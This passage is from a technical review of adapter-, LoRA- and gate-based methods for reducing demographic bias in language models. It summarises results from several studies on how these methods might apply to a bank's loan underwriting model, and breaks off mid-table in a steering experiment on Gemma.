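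They tested DAM on three kinds of text. The first was online biographies without names or pronouns, where the task was to identify the person's occupation. The second was a set of tweets that the model had to sort by whether they were hateful, abusive, spam or normal, with race labels that the researchers inferred from dialect. For the last set, also tweets, the model predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the protected attributes were the author's gender and age group. After training, Kumar and colleagues froze each model and trained five new classifiers to recover the attribute, then reported the most successful one. The results for BERT-Base, in percent, were:

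| Text and attribute | Attribute recovered, task adapter only | Attribute recovered, DAM | Chance | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 67.8 | 58.9 | 50 | 84.8 / 84.9 |
| Hate speech tweets, race | 95.9 | 73.5 | 50 | 82.3 / 84.8 |
| Mention tweets, gender | 70.0 | 51.6 | 50 | 92.3 / 92.4 |
| Mention tweets, age | 42.9 | 22.0 | 20 | 92.3 / 92.4 |

The correction removed about half of the recoverable signal above chance on the biographies and the hate speech tweets, and nearly all of it on the mention tweets. Dialect is probably the hardest to hide because it affects wording throughout the tweet, and the model needs much of that wording to judge whether the tweet is abusive.

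Freezing the base model made little difference here. Adversarial training of all the weights left gender recoverable at 58.4% and race at 73.0%, almost the same as DAM. A single adapter trained on the task and against the adversary together did somewhat worse, at 60.9% and 78.0%. But DAM trains 24.8 million weights for one attribute, more than a fifth as many as BERT has, while the single adapter trains 4.4 million. The extra capacity may explain part of DAM's advantage.

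The main limitation for the bank is that these experiments measured only what a classifier could recover. Kumar and colleagues point out that their method isn't directly designed to treat each group equally well.

### Gender compared with race and religion

*An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) compared adapters with two other small modules. Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors to every attention sub-layer, as if extra tokens came before the text. Prompt tuning adds them only at the model's input. Xie and Lukasiewicz trained all three on Wikipedia text with swapped words while keeping the base model frozen. For gender debiasing, the adapters and prefixes had roughly 300,000 weights each, and the prompts had about 12,000.

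The percentages below show how often each model preferred the stereotyped sentence, averaged over five training runs. As before, 50% counts as unbiased.

| Gender | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | BERT, StereoSet | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.3 | 60.3 | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.1 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 61.9 |
| Prefix tuning | 53.6 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 61.4 |
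| Prompt tuning | 57.6 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 61.3 |
| Adapters | 51.7 | 56.0 | 52.3 | 60.3 |

Adapters did best in every column, ahead of full fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model. Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that full fine-tuning tends to overfit. Full fine-tuning also harmed GPT-2's ability to predict text much more than adapters did. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, rose from 29.7 to 81.8 with full fine-tuning and to 35.3 with adapters.

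The small adapters that had worked for gender were not enough for race and religion, so the researchers made the middle layer 12 to 24 times as wide. The results were still inconsistent. The table also includes SelfDebias for comparison. This method needs no training. It prompts the model for biased text and lowers the probability of words that the prompt makes more likely.

| | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | BERT, StereoSet | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, StereoSet |
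|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: original model | 62.3 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 58.9 |
| Race: adapters | 57.2 | 59.1 | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| Race: SelfDebias | 56.7 | 54.3 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Religion: original model | 62.9 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 63.3 |
| Religion: adapters | 68.0 | 58.9 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Religion: SelfDebias | 56.2 | 57.3 | 58.1 | 60.5 |

Of the eight adapter scores, three fell by a statistically significant amount, two fell slightly, and three rose. SelfDebias came closer to 50% in all eight cases, though it made BERT noticeably worse at predicting text. Prompt tuning produced the most extreme result, raising BERT's religion score on CrowS-Pairs from 62.9% to 83.1%. That benchmark has only 105 pairs about religion, so small changes mean little, but this one is far too large to be noise in the test.

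Xie and Lukasiewicz think the word lists are the cause. Their lists for race and religion are shorter than the one for gender, and more of the words are ambiguous. For example, "black" and "white" usually refer to colours, and swapping them in a sentence about paint teaches the model nothing about people.

Swapping is also harder with more than two groups. If a sentence mentions two of three religions, the three religions can fill the two positions in six ways, five of which differ from the original. The researchers sampled only two of those five for each sentence. Changing "he" to "she" usually leaves a sensible sentence, but changing "church" to "mosque" in a sentence about Christmas makes it strange or false. The method also balances only the words on its list, and in loan files, race is more likely to show up in a name or an address than in a word like "Asian".

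The training also affected factual knowledge, even though the base model's weights didn't change. Xie and Lukasiewicz tested the gender-debiased models on four sets of facts, counting an answer as right if it was among the model's ten most likely words. On one set, Google-RE, BERT's score fell from 28.7% to 22.0% with adapters, a loss of nearly a quarter of the facts it had retrieved. It lost 5.2 points on another set and less on the remaining two. GPT-2 with adapters improved slightly on all four, perhaps because it learned facts from the Wikipedia text. These figures come from a single training run. Xie and Lukasiewicz conclude that the methods largely preserve knowledge, which is fair for GPT-2 but understates BERT's losses.

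### Longer lists and combined adapters

If short word lists were the problem, longer ones should help. In *MAFIA*, Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024) collected group terms from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model from OpenAI suggest a counterpart for each. After discarding rare words, they had 156 pairs for race and 86 for religion, compared with 7 and 6 in an earlier set of lists. The gender list grew only from 57 pairs to 68.

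BERT adapters trained with the new lists reduced the race and religion scores. On StereoSet, race fell from 57.0% to 51.9% and religion from 59.7% to 55.3%. On CrowS-Pairs, race fell from 62.3% to 58.9%. Religion fell from 62.9% to 60.0%, but that is a change in only three of 105 answers.

The adapters also made BERT worse at modelling language. On StereoSet, the rate at which it preferred a meaningful completion to a meaningless one fell from 84.2% to 80.2% with the race adapter, to 79.4% with the religion adapter and to 70.4% with the gender adapter. A model that chose at random would have a perfect stereotype score of 50%, so some of the apparent improvement may come from lost competence. In the experiments by Xie and Lukasiewicz, adapters reduced gender bias by about as much without this loss.

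The problem was clearer on a practical task, rating the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Jain and colleagues froze BERT and one debiasing adapter, then trained a task adapter on top. They measured bias as the average difference between the ratings when only the group word changed. The gender adapter halved this difference for gender, from 0.18 to 0.09. But the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings fell from 0.78 to 0.66, and with the race adapter it fell to 0.46.

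The adapters had made the model give nearly the same rating to everything. Two sentences about a plane flying from New York to Los Angeles mean almost the same thing, and BERT rated them 4.09. With the race adapter, the rating was 2.51. The gender adapter caused the opposite error, rating a man flying a plane and a train crash at 3.16 when BERT had given 1.25. A model that gives every pair the same rating has a Δ of zero. Jain and colleagues therefore combine the two measures into what they call useful fairness:

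ρ × (1 − Δ)

Averaged over gender, race and religion, BERT scored 0.69 by this measure, and 0.60 with the gender adapter. An underwriting model could fail in the same way if an adapter pushed every applicant's risk score towards the middle. The gap between groups would shrink, but so would the difference in scores between good and bad applications.

To avoid this, Jain and colleagues' method, MAFIA, combines separate adapters for gender, race, religion and profession with a fusion layer trained only on the task. MAFIA raised the correlation to 0.84, reduced the average Δ from 0.11 to 0.07, and scored 0.77 for useful fairness. A single adapter trained on all four kinds of swapped text did worse, with a correlation of 0.71 and no reduction in the average Δ. It is less clear that the adapters' debiasing training explains the gain over plain BERT, because the fusion layer adds weights that train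 on the task and plain BERT had no such layer.

Debiasing for one attribute also affected others. The race adapter raised Δ for religion from 0.07 to 0.19. The bank should therefore rerun its tests for every protected attribute after correcting one.

### Adapters with no fairness objective

Most companies that use adapters train them only on the task. *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules* (Bui and von der Wense, 2024) examines how this affects fairness by comparing bottleneck adapters and LoRA with full fine-tuning. The experiments used BERT, GPT-2 and two sizes of RoBERTa on two datasets of toxic comments and one of biographies, and each result was averaged over five training runs.

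The small modules were nearly as accurate as full fine-tuning, usually within one percentage point, but their effect on fairness varied. The researchers measured the difference in error rates between comments that mention a group and comments that don't. In the smaller toxicity dataset, LoRA increased this difference by 4.9 points for religion in the large RoBERTa model and reduced it by 4.7 points for race in the smaller one. Results for female-dominated or male-dominated occupations in the biographies were also mixed.

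Bui and von der Wense did find that using an adapter instead of full fine-tuning changed little for groups the fully fine-tuned model had little bias towards, but could greatly reduce or increase the bias where it was already large. Part of this pattern could be due to chance, since the measured gap for a group with few examples is more likely to be large and to differ from one model to the next. Either way, choosing LoRA to save memory doesn't replace a fairness objective, and the bank can't assume that the results of a fairness test on a fully fine-tuned model also hold for its LoRA version.

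A medical experiment had more favourable results. In *mFARM*, Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion weights on hospital records. The models had to decide whether a patient needed immediate emergency care, or whether to prescribe opioid painkillers. Each case came in 13 versions with the same clinical facts. One version left out race and gender, and the other 12 combined four racial groups with three gender categories.

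A model can look fair because it always chooses the cautious answer, such as sending everyone to emergency care. In one study, fine-tuning with LoRA stopped this behaviour and raised accuracy while maintaining fairness. This is encouraging for the bank, whose model might otherwise refer every application to a human.

There are two reasons for caution. The training cases also came in 13 versions with the same right answer, so training on them could teach a model to ignore race and gender, much like counterfactual data augmentation. Ordinary loan files offer no such lesson. The fairness score also treats any difference that isn't statistically significant as no difference at all. For each of five measures, it is

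1 − (sum of the significant effect sizes / number of group comparisons)

so a smaller test set can make the same model look fairer. The opioid test had 273 cases and the emergency test had 1,020. Adappanavar and colleagues also found that fairness deteriorated significantly when the prompt contained less information about the patient, so the bank should include incomplete applications in its tests.

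### Correcting bias during preference training

The most recent of these experiments is *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), by researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. It studied what happens when the people who rate a model's answers are biased. This bias comes from the training data, not the base model, but the experiment shows how well LoRA can learn a bias and how well a changed objective can prevent that.

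They added a signature to each answer in an existing dataset, using first names that signal a gender and a race. They then simulated 60 annotators with known biases, most of whom favoured women's names and names common among Black Americans. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers and assumes that annotators judge only quality. If r₁ and r₂ are the quality scores of two answers, the chance that an annotator prefers the first is

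σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ converts any number into a probability. BA-DPO adds a term for bias:

σ(r₁ − r₂ + θ(δ₁ − δ₂))

Here δ is 1 if the answer carries a given attribute, such as a woman's name, and 0 if it doesn't. The parameter θ measures how much annotators favour that attribute. Because θ can account for votes that the attribute influenced, training pushes the model less towards learning that preference. The finished model runs without θ.

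Ferrara and colleagues trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before preference training, the model gave women's names a probability of 46.5% when signing an answer. This rose to 96.7% after training with ordinary DPO, but only to 49.2% with BA-DPO. The probability of names common among Black Americans rose from 52.1% to 98.6% with DPO and to 55.5% with BA-DPO. BA-DPO prevented 95% of the shift for gender and 93% of the shift for race, with no measurable loss in answer quality. Results on Mistral-7B were almost the same.

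The outcome depended on the training settings. In a smaller Qwen model, LoRA with BA-DPO removed 93% of the gender shift and 84% of the race shift. With a learning rate four times as high, it removed only 72% and 55%, because the model absorbed the bias before θ had grown large enough to account for it. Engineers also have to specify each attribute in advance. When the researchers fully fine-tuned the same Qwen model and specified only gender, the race bias remained and only 28% of the gender shift disappeared.

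By default, BA-DPO doesn't correct a bias that the model already has. Adding an amount c to the quality score of every answer with the attribute and subtracting c from θ leaves every predicted vote the same, so we can't tell from the votes whether the annotators are biased or answers signed by women really are better. In practice, training leaves the model's preference, including any inherited bias, roughly where it started.

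Removing an existing bias requires someone to choose a target. Ferrara and colleagues chose equal probabilities for a Qwen model that DPO had already biased. They took the model's own answers, made two versions of each, signed with names that differed in gender or race, and trained the model to make both versions equally probable. Over three runs, the model's preference for women's names fell from about 96% to 50% on average, and its preference for names common among Black Americans fell from 99% to 47%. This experiment used full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that an adapter could do the same, although LoRA had closely matched full fine-tuning on this model in the earlier test.

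A model can give two groups equal probability and still produce unequal output. Before any preference training, the Qwen model gave the two racial groups of names about equal probability, yet 79% of the answers it signed had a name common among Black Americans. Many of those names begin with the same few tokens, such as "La", and the usual way of generating text discards less likely tokens, which removed many of the other names. The bank should measure the decisions its system actually produces as well as the probabilities behind them.

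### How large a correction to expect

Stereotype scores make the effect of an adapter look small because they start close to 50%, the unbiased score. If bias is measured as the distance from 50%, the gender adapters tested by Xie and Lukasiewicz removed 77% of the bias in BERT on CrowS-Pairs but 41% on StereoSet. In GPT-2, they removed 67% and 18%, respectively. The measured reduction evidently depends heavily on the benchmark, so a bank that reads about a 77% reduction shouldn't expect the same in its own system.

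The evidence for debiasing adapters is still strongest for gender, so a bank whose tests found a gender gap could reasonably start with swapped text. For race, longer word lists seem to help, but the bank would probably get more relevant training data by swapping names and neighbourhoods in its own loan files while keeping the right decision the same. Either way, it should measure approval gaps, factual accuracy and the model's ability to distinguish applicants who repaid from those who defaulted, both before and after adding the adapter. If the gap closes only because that ability has fallen, the adapter has made the underwriting worse without making it meaningfully fairer.

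## What does a gate add, and what can it not do?

Most debiasing adapters tested so far apply one fixed correction to every input. If the correction is too strong, the bank has to retrain the adapter, and the adapter also changes decisions that were already fair. A gate can help with both problems by making the correction's strength adjustable or by applying the correction only to certain inputs.

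### A gate with a dial

ConGater, short for Controllable Gate Adapter, is the gate that Masoudian and colleagues place after each transformer layer. A small network reads the hidden state h and computes a vector v of the same length:

v = W₂ · tanh(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂, while tanh is a fixed function that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Each number x in v then becomes a gate value:

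g(x) = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + eˣ)

The model multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its gate value and passes the result to the next layer. The symbol ω (omega) controls the gate's strength. Training doesn't change ω, and whoever runs the model can set it anywhere from 0 to 1. At ω = 0, the logarithm in the formula is 0, so every gate value is 1 and the hidden state passes through unchanged. At ω = 1, the formula becomes the ordinary sigmoid, an S-shaped function that comes close to 0 when x is very negative. For x = −2, the gate value is 1 at ω = 0, 0.485 at ω = 0.5 and 0.119 at ω = 1.

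Setting the dial halfway gives more than half the effect. If c stands for log₂(ω + 1) and σ for the sigmoid, the formula is the same as

g(x) = (1 − c) + c · σ(x)

At ω = 0.5, c is 0.585, so a single gate mixes 41.5% of the original hidden state with 58.5% of the fully gated one. The effect on the whole model is less regular, because each gate changes the hidden states that later gates receive.

Training alternates between two steps. Masoudian and colleagues first set ω to 0 and train the task weights on the task alone. They then set ω to 1, freeze those weights, and train the gate to minimise

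task loss − λ × adversary's loss

The adversary is a group of five small classifiers, and λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding the attribute relative to the task. The gate can also be added to a finished model. In both cases, the model is trained only at the lowest and highest values of ω, so a bank that wanted to use ω = 0.5 would have to test that setting separately.

### Limits that follow from the formula

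The fraction 1 / (1 + eˣ) is always less than 1, so a gate value is always greater than 1 − log₂(ω + 1). At ω = 0.5, this lower bound is 0.415, so the gate can't shrink any entry of the hidden state by more than a factor of about 2.4.

A half-open gate cannot remove every difference between two applicants, because its values cannot fall below a floor of 0.415. It removes a difference by scaling the applicants' numbers to the same result. If an entry is 2 for one applicant and 3 for the other, gate values of 0.9 and 0.6 turn both into 1.8. If the entries are 2 and 6, one gate value would have to be three times the other, which is impossible when both must lie between 0.415 and 1. At ω = 1, the floor is 0 and this restriction disappears.

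A gate also cannot change the sign of any entry in the hidden state, at any setting, because gate values are always positive. Suppose one entry were positive for every applicant with a typically Black name and negative for every applicant with a typically White one. Even if a fully active gate shrank that entry to a thousandth of its size, a probe that checked only the sign would still identify the group every time. An adapter could remove this signal, because adding a number to an entry can change its sign.

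This limit applies to a single gate, and the rest of the model may still lose the information. The next layer combines many entries, and larger ones can outweigh a tiny one. ConGater's earlier gates also change what the later layers compute, so the signs may no longer differ between groups by the last layer. If they still differ there, the last gate can't remove that difference.

A gate also can't fill gaps in knowledge, because it can only weaken signals that the base model already produces.

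### What ConGater removed

Masoudian and colleagues tested ConGater on the same three kinds of text that Kumar and colleagues had used for DAM, which combines separately trained adapters. The table gives the balanced accuracy, in percent, of new probes for BERT-Base, with ConGater at ω = 1.

| Text and attribute | Full fine-tuning, no correction | Adapter trained against an adversary | ConGater | Chance |
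|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 67.3 | 61.9 | 58.7 | 50 |
| Hate speech tweets, dialect | 92.9 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 50 |
| Mention tweets, gender | 69.6 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 50 |
| Mention tweets, age | 42.3 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 20 |

Compared with full fine-tuning, ConGater removed half of the recoverable gender signal above chance from the biographies and 59% of the dialect signal from the hate speech tweets. Task accuracy was 85.0% on the biographies, against 84.6% without the correction, and 81.0% on the hate speech tweets with or without it. The results for RoBERTa were weaker. Its gender signal in the biographies fell from 66.2% to 61.4%, about the same as when all the weights were trained against an adversary (61.6%).

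The table does not establish that multiplying works better than adding. In these experiments, Masoudian and colleagues alternated between training all of BERT's layers on the task and training the gates, whereas the adapter used a frozen BERT. Comparing ConGater with DAM would also be uneven, because Kumar and colleagues reported the best of five probes and Masoudian and colleagues reported the average, which makes ConGater look better.

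The search experiment is closer to the bank's situation because the researchers added the gate to a finished model. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to rank passages for 215 search queries where gender-neutral results matter. The ranking score is 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, averaged over the queries. The fairness score measures how neutral the top ten passages are, based on their gendered words.

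| Model | Ranking quality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| ConGater, ω = 0 | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.917 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| ConGater, ω = 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |
| Full fine-tuning for fairness | 0.079 | 0.972 |
| Adapter trained for fairness | 0.023 | 0.965 |

Setting ConGater's gate to full strength lowered ranking quality by 28%. That is a large loss, but full fine-tuning to about the same level of fairness lowered it by 66%. The gate's main practical advantage is that every ConGater row comes from the same trained model, while the other two methods needed a new training run for each change in strength.

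Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. As Masoudian and colleagues raised ω on the biographies, the model stopped misclassifying one female professor as a teacher but began misclassifying a female physician, whose biography mentions botox treatments, as a nurse. A bank with an adjustable gate should therefore list the decisions that change at the setting it plans to use.

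Hiding gender from probes didn't reliably make the model treat men and women equally. The gap in true-positive rates fell only slightly on the biographies and the hate speech tweets, and Masoudian and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of fairness don't necessarily go together. When they combined a gender gate and an age gate by multiplying their values, changing the setting for one attribute also changed how well probes could read the other.

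Some designs use a gate to restore information rather than hold it back. In *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026), the model first weakens the directions in the hidden state that carry protected attributes. Each attribute then has a gate, with a value between 0 and 1, that sets how much of a small correction for that attribute to add back where the recommendations need it.

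### Gates that decide when to correct

ConGater runs on every input, whereas *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) uses a detector to switch a LoRA correction on or off for each input. The detector is a small classifier that reads hidden states from a middle layer and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The system adds the LoRA update to the model's weights for that input only if the score exceeds a threshold.

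The gate that Zhou and colleagues call a bias detector is trained to identify members of a disadvantaged group, whether or not the model is about to treat them unfairly. In the bank's case, it would estimate each applicant's race.

The LoRA correction is meant to make the disadvantaged group's hidden states more like the majority's. For each member of the disadvantaged group, training pulls the hidden state towards the average for majority members with the same right answer and pushes it away from the average for a different answer. In the underwriting model, the hidden states of creditworthy Black applicants would move towards those of creditworthy White applicants and away from those of applicants who are likely to default.

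A correction like this may help the disadvantaged group and slightly harm the majority. Let q be the disadvantaged group's share of all applicants, t the share of that group the detector catches, and f the share of the majority it flags by mistake. If the correction raises accuracy by a for the disadvantaged group and lowers it by b for the majority, overall accuracy changes by

q·t·a − (1 − q)·f·b

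It doesn't fall as long as

t / f ≥ ((1 − q) / q) × (b / a)

Suppose that 10% of the bank's applicants belong to the disadvantaged group, and that the correction raises their accuracy by 8 percentage points but lowers everyone else's by 2. To avoid lowering overall accuracy, the detector has to flag members of the group at least 2.25 times as often as other applicants. One of FairNet's detectors was trained without group labels and looked for unusual hidden states. In a test on photographs, it caught 74.2% of the disadvantaged group and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the rest. At those rates, the bank's overall accuracy would rise by about 0.5 points, whereas applying the correction to everyone would lower it by 1 point.

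The formula assumes that the correction would help the applicants the detector misses as much as those it catches. If the detector mostly catches applicants whom the model already judges correctly, the actual benefit will be smaller than the formula predicts.

Zhou and colleagues tested FairNet on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task where BERT does worse when the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" or "never". They trained the detector with labels for only part of the data.

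| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no correction | 82.6% | 67.3% |
| Correction on every input | 81.0% | 77.2% |
| Correction with the detector | 82.6% | 76.5% |

The detector restored all of the lost accuracy and reduced the worst group's improvement by less than a point. This is good evidence that a gate can be useful, though a negation is much easier to detect than a biased loan decision.

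The results on hate speech bear more directly on social bias. With one module for race and another for gender, the average racial difference in BERT's true-positive and false-positive rates fell from 20.1 to 9.8 percentage points. The gender difference fell from 12.9 to 8.2 points, and accuracy hardly changed. DistilBERT's racial difference fell much less, from 26.5 to 23.0 points. Its gender gap on another measure, how often it gave the positive answer, grew from 7.4 to 12.9 points.

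FairNet's best scores come from a version that uses each person's true group label, including when the model is in use. That version doesn't rely on a detector, which can make mistakes, so a bank that doesn't know its applicants' race shouldn't expect the same results.

### A missed case and a false alarm

If the bank had 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them from the disadvantaged group, a detector with the rates from the photograph test would catch 742 members of that group and miss 258. It would also flag 694 of the other 9,000 applicants. The false alarm rate is under 8%, but because the other group is nine times as large, almost half of the corrections would go to people they weren't designed for.

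For example, if the detector gives one of the 258 applicants a score of 0.45, just below a threshold of 0.5, the LoRA update stays off. If the uncorrected model would have denied her because of her neighbourhood, she is still denied, however good the update is.

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch her but would also produce more false alarms. When Zhou and colleagues made this change in the photograph test, using a better detector trained with labels, it caught 96.7% of the group, up from 94.1%, but the false alarm rate rose from 3.5% to 6.3%. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points for the worst group and fell by 0.3 points overall.

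False alarms do more damage when the gate confuses bias with evidence. Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, built a gate that monitors a model while it reasons through questions from BBQ. After each step of reasoning, the gate computes

b = P(stereotyped answer) − P("not enough information")

from the model's own probabilities, and sets b to 0 if the result is negative. It subtracts a small allowance from each score and keeps a running total, which can't fall below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the system inserts a message asking the model to reconsider. The correction is therefore a piece of text rather than an adapter, but a gate for an adapter could use the same signal and would have the same problem.

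In one ambiguous question about social class, Qwen2.5-7B reasoned that a judge probably had a formal education, although the text didn't mention one. That step scored 0.79. With the default allowance of 0.30 and threshold of 0.45, one such step is enough to trigger the gate, since 0.79 − 0.30 = 0.49. The model changed its answer from "The judge" to "Can't answer", which was correct.

In the text of another question, a son had previously been caught drinking and driving. The model repeated this fact in its reasoning, and because the son was also the stereotyped answer, the score was 1.00, higher than for the judge. The gate fired, and the model changed its correct answer to "not enough information".

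Across six open-weight models, on questions with enough information to answer, the gate turned 3,112 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 761 wrong ones. Accuracy on these questions fell in five of the six models, by as much as 15.6 points. On ambiguous questions, where "not enough information" is always the right answer, accuracy rose in all six. Testing such a gate only on ambiguous questions would therefore make it look effective and miss the errors it introduces elsewhere.

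Kim and colleagues tried changing the threshold in one model, and it didn't solve the problem. The signal is the same whether the model relies on a stereotype or on evidence that agrees with one, so no threshold can separate the two. In underwriting, a similar gate might fire whenever the model leaned towards denying someone from a group stereotyped as unreliable borrowers, even if the applicant had defaulted last year. The bank should include such applicants in its tests, since a gate like this is most likely to make mistakes on them.

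### Can a model check itself for bias?

An engineer can prompt a model to check its own output for bias instead of training a detector. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) does this for every word as the model writes. Its "Bias Guard" prompts the model to judge whether the next word could reinforce a stereotype in that context, and correction starts only if the answer is "yes". The guard flagged 6.5% of words in Qwen 2.5, 13% in GPT-4o-mini, 19.5% in Llama 3.2 and 95.5% in Gemma 3.

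A gate that fires on nearly every word is no longer selective, but Qwen's low rate doesn't prove that its gate works. Raheem calls the gates in Qwen and GPT-4o-mini well calibrated, but he measured only how often they fired, not whether they fired on the right words. Qwen may have flagged few words because it generated few biased ones, or because it failed to detect the biased ones it generated. The models' rates also come from different texts, because each model generated its own 20-word continuations of just ten prompts.

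A gate may miss the same biases as the model it checks, depending on what the gate reads. If a model treats two applications differently, its hidden states must differ somewhere, so a detector that reads the right layer has access to the difference even if the model would never label it as bias. Such a detector is limited mainly by its training examples. A gate that prompts the model for a judgement can find only what the model has learned to label as a stereotype. A model that learned in pretraining to associate people from a certain neighbourhood with unpaid loans may well treat the neighbourhood as ordinary evidence, both when it makes a decision and when it checks that decision.

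An obvious remedy is to use a different model as the judge. Kim and colleagues tried this in a version of their gate where GPT-4o-mini scores each reasoning step for reliance on stereotypes.

| Judge | Interventions per question | Accuracy, enough information | Accuracy, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 92.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini itself | 0.33 | 90.1% | 95.2% |
| Independent model | 0.16 | 89.7% | 93.7% |

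The independent judge intervened half as often as the self-judge, and its accuracy wasn't significantly different on either kind of question. With only 252 questions of each kind, the test could have missed a modest difference. The two judges may also share many blind spots, since models seem to learn roughly the same stereotypes from any ordinary collection of web text. Neither judge clearly improved on having no gate, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini already did well on these questions.

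In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make the gate less dependent on the model's own judgement. They store descriptions of 3,953 gender stereotypes, such as the idea that women lack technical competence. A separate small model turns each input into a vector and compares it with the stored descriptions. If the cosine similarity to any of them reaches 0.60, the system switches on a LoRA adapter. They trained the adapter so that adding a stereotype to the prompt changes the model's answer as little as possible.

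The improvements were modest. Phi-4-mini preferred the stereotype on 55.6% of CrowS-Pairs sentences, down from 59.1%, and Qwen3-4B did so on 56.3%, down from 57.5%. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, Phi-4-mini's remaining errors became less one-sided, but its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.5%.

These benchmarks suit the gate because their sentences express stereotypes openly and so tend to resemble the stored descriptions. A mortgage application from a woman contains a name, an income and an address, and probably doesn't resemble any of those descriptions. The adapter could then stay off in the cases the bank cares about. Lan and colleagues avoid relying on the model's self-assessment, but their gate can miss bias that the input doesn't mention.

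A model that detects a bias may not correct it. *Self-Debias* (2026) forced models to begin their reasoning with a biased step, such as the claim that CEO roles require dominance. In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, the models then wrote a word like "Wait" or "But", which suggests that they had detected a problem. The biased step still lowered accuracy in every model tested.

Self-checking can also add more model calls than it saves. In Raheem's most effective method, a judge criticises a biased word and the model revises it. For GPT-4o-mini, this took an average of 2.23 calls per word without the Bias Guard and 2.72 with it. The guard cut calls to the judge by more than half, but running it added one call per word.

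### Gates that protect old knowledge

Engineers also use gates to stop an adapter from damaging the base model's existing abilities. In *Neutral Residues*, Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou (2025) taught Google's Gemma-2B a new language while trying to preserve its English. They froze the model, added adapters with 20% as many weights as the model, and multiplied each adapter's output by a gate. One in ten training texts was English, and on those they penalised any nonzero adapter output. The gate so learned to keep the adapter's output near zero on English and let it act on the new language.

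They repeated this for French, Danish, Hungarian and Slovak. The table shows average scores on standard tests across the four languages.

| Method | English | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.2 | 37.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.3 | 42.6 |
| LoRA | 49.1 | 40.8 |
| Adapters without a gate | 50.9 | 41.1 |
| Adapters with a gate | 52.4 | 42.1 |

The gated adapters learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning did, and their English scores fell by less than a point, compared with about six points for full fine-tuning.

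The type of gate made a difference. Signe Talla and colleagues compared a sigmoid gate with a ReLU gate. In a smaller model that had learned only English, the English score went from 47.0 to 47.1 with the ReLU gate but fell to 45.2 with the sigmoid gate. The two gates also had different training objectives, which may explain part of the gap. But a sigmoid never reaches zero, so it always lets some of the adapter's output through, while ReLU can output exactly zero and shut the adapter off.

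A gate like this could help the bank teach its model about a new region without making the model's other decisions worse. But it would not correct bias in those other decisions, because the base model's bias remains wherever the gate closes.

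## What remains inside a model whose answers look fair?

The bank's corrected model may pass every test of its answers while its hidden states still contain the old association. Tripathy and Buckmann, researchers at the Bank of England, looked for this problem in mortgage decisions.

### Equal approvals, different hidden states

Researchers created 1,500 pairs of invented loan applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The researchers gave the applications to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model with 48 layers, and blocked every answer except "A" for approve and "B" for deny.

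Gemma approved 27.27% of the White-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Its decision differed in only 22 pairs. It approved only the White-named version in 12 of them and only the Black-named version in 10. Gemma's confidence, measured as its score for "A" minus its score for "B", showed no significant racial difference either. It approved applicants with higher credit scores more often, so its decisions evidently depended on what was in the files.

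To look inside the model, the researchers took the hidden state of each application's last token and computed, at every layer,

μ = average of (h for the Black name − h for the White name)

The length of μ grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this to mean that the model amplifies a racial signal and then flattens it just before answering.

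The lengths alone don't establish that. At both layer 24 and layer 46, μ was about 1% of the size of a typical hidden state. Hidden states get larger from layer to layer, so the racial difference grew roughly in proportion to them between those two layers. The collapse in the last layer may also be mostly a change of scale. If Gemma had erased the difference there, the two hidden states in a pair should have become more alike, but their cosine similarity, which had been close to 1 until then, fell somewhat.

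### Reversing decisions by steering

To test whether this difference can affect decisions, the researchers steered Gemma on 100 of the pairs. Before steering, Gemma had approved 32 of the White-named applications and 31 of the Black-named ones. The researchers multiplied μ by a strength of up to 40, then added it to the hidden state at one layer to push an application towards the Black-named group, or subtracted it to push the application towards the White-named group.

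| Applications | Pushed towards | Change tested | Effect in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-named, approved | Black names | Approval to denial | Almost all reversed |
| Black-named, approved | White names | Approval to denial | Little |
| White-named, denied | Black names | Denial to approval | Little |
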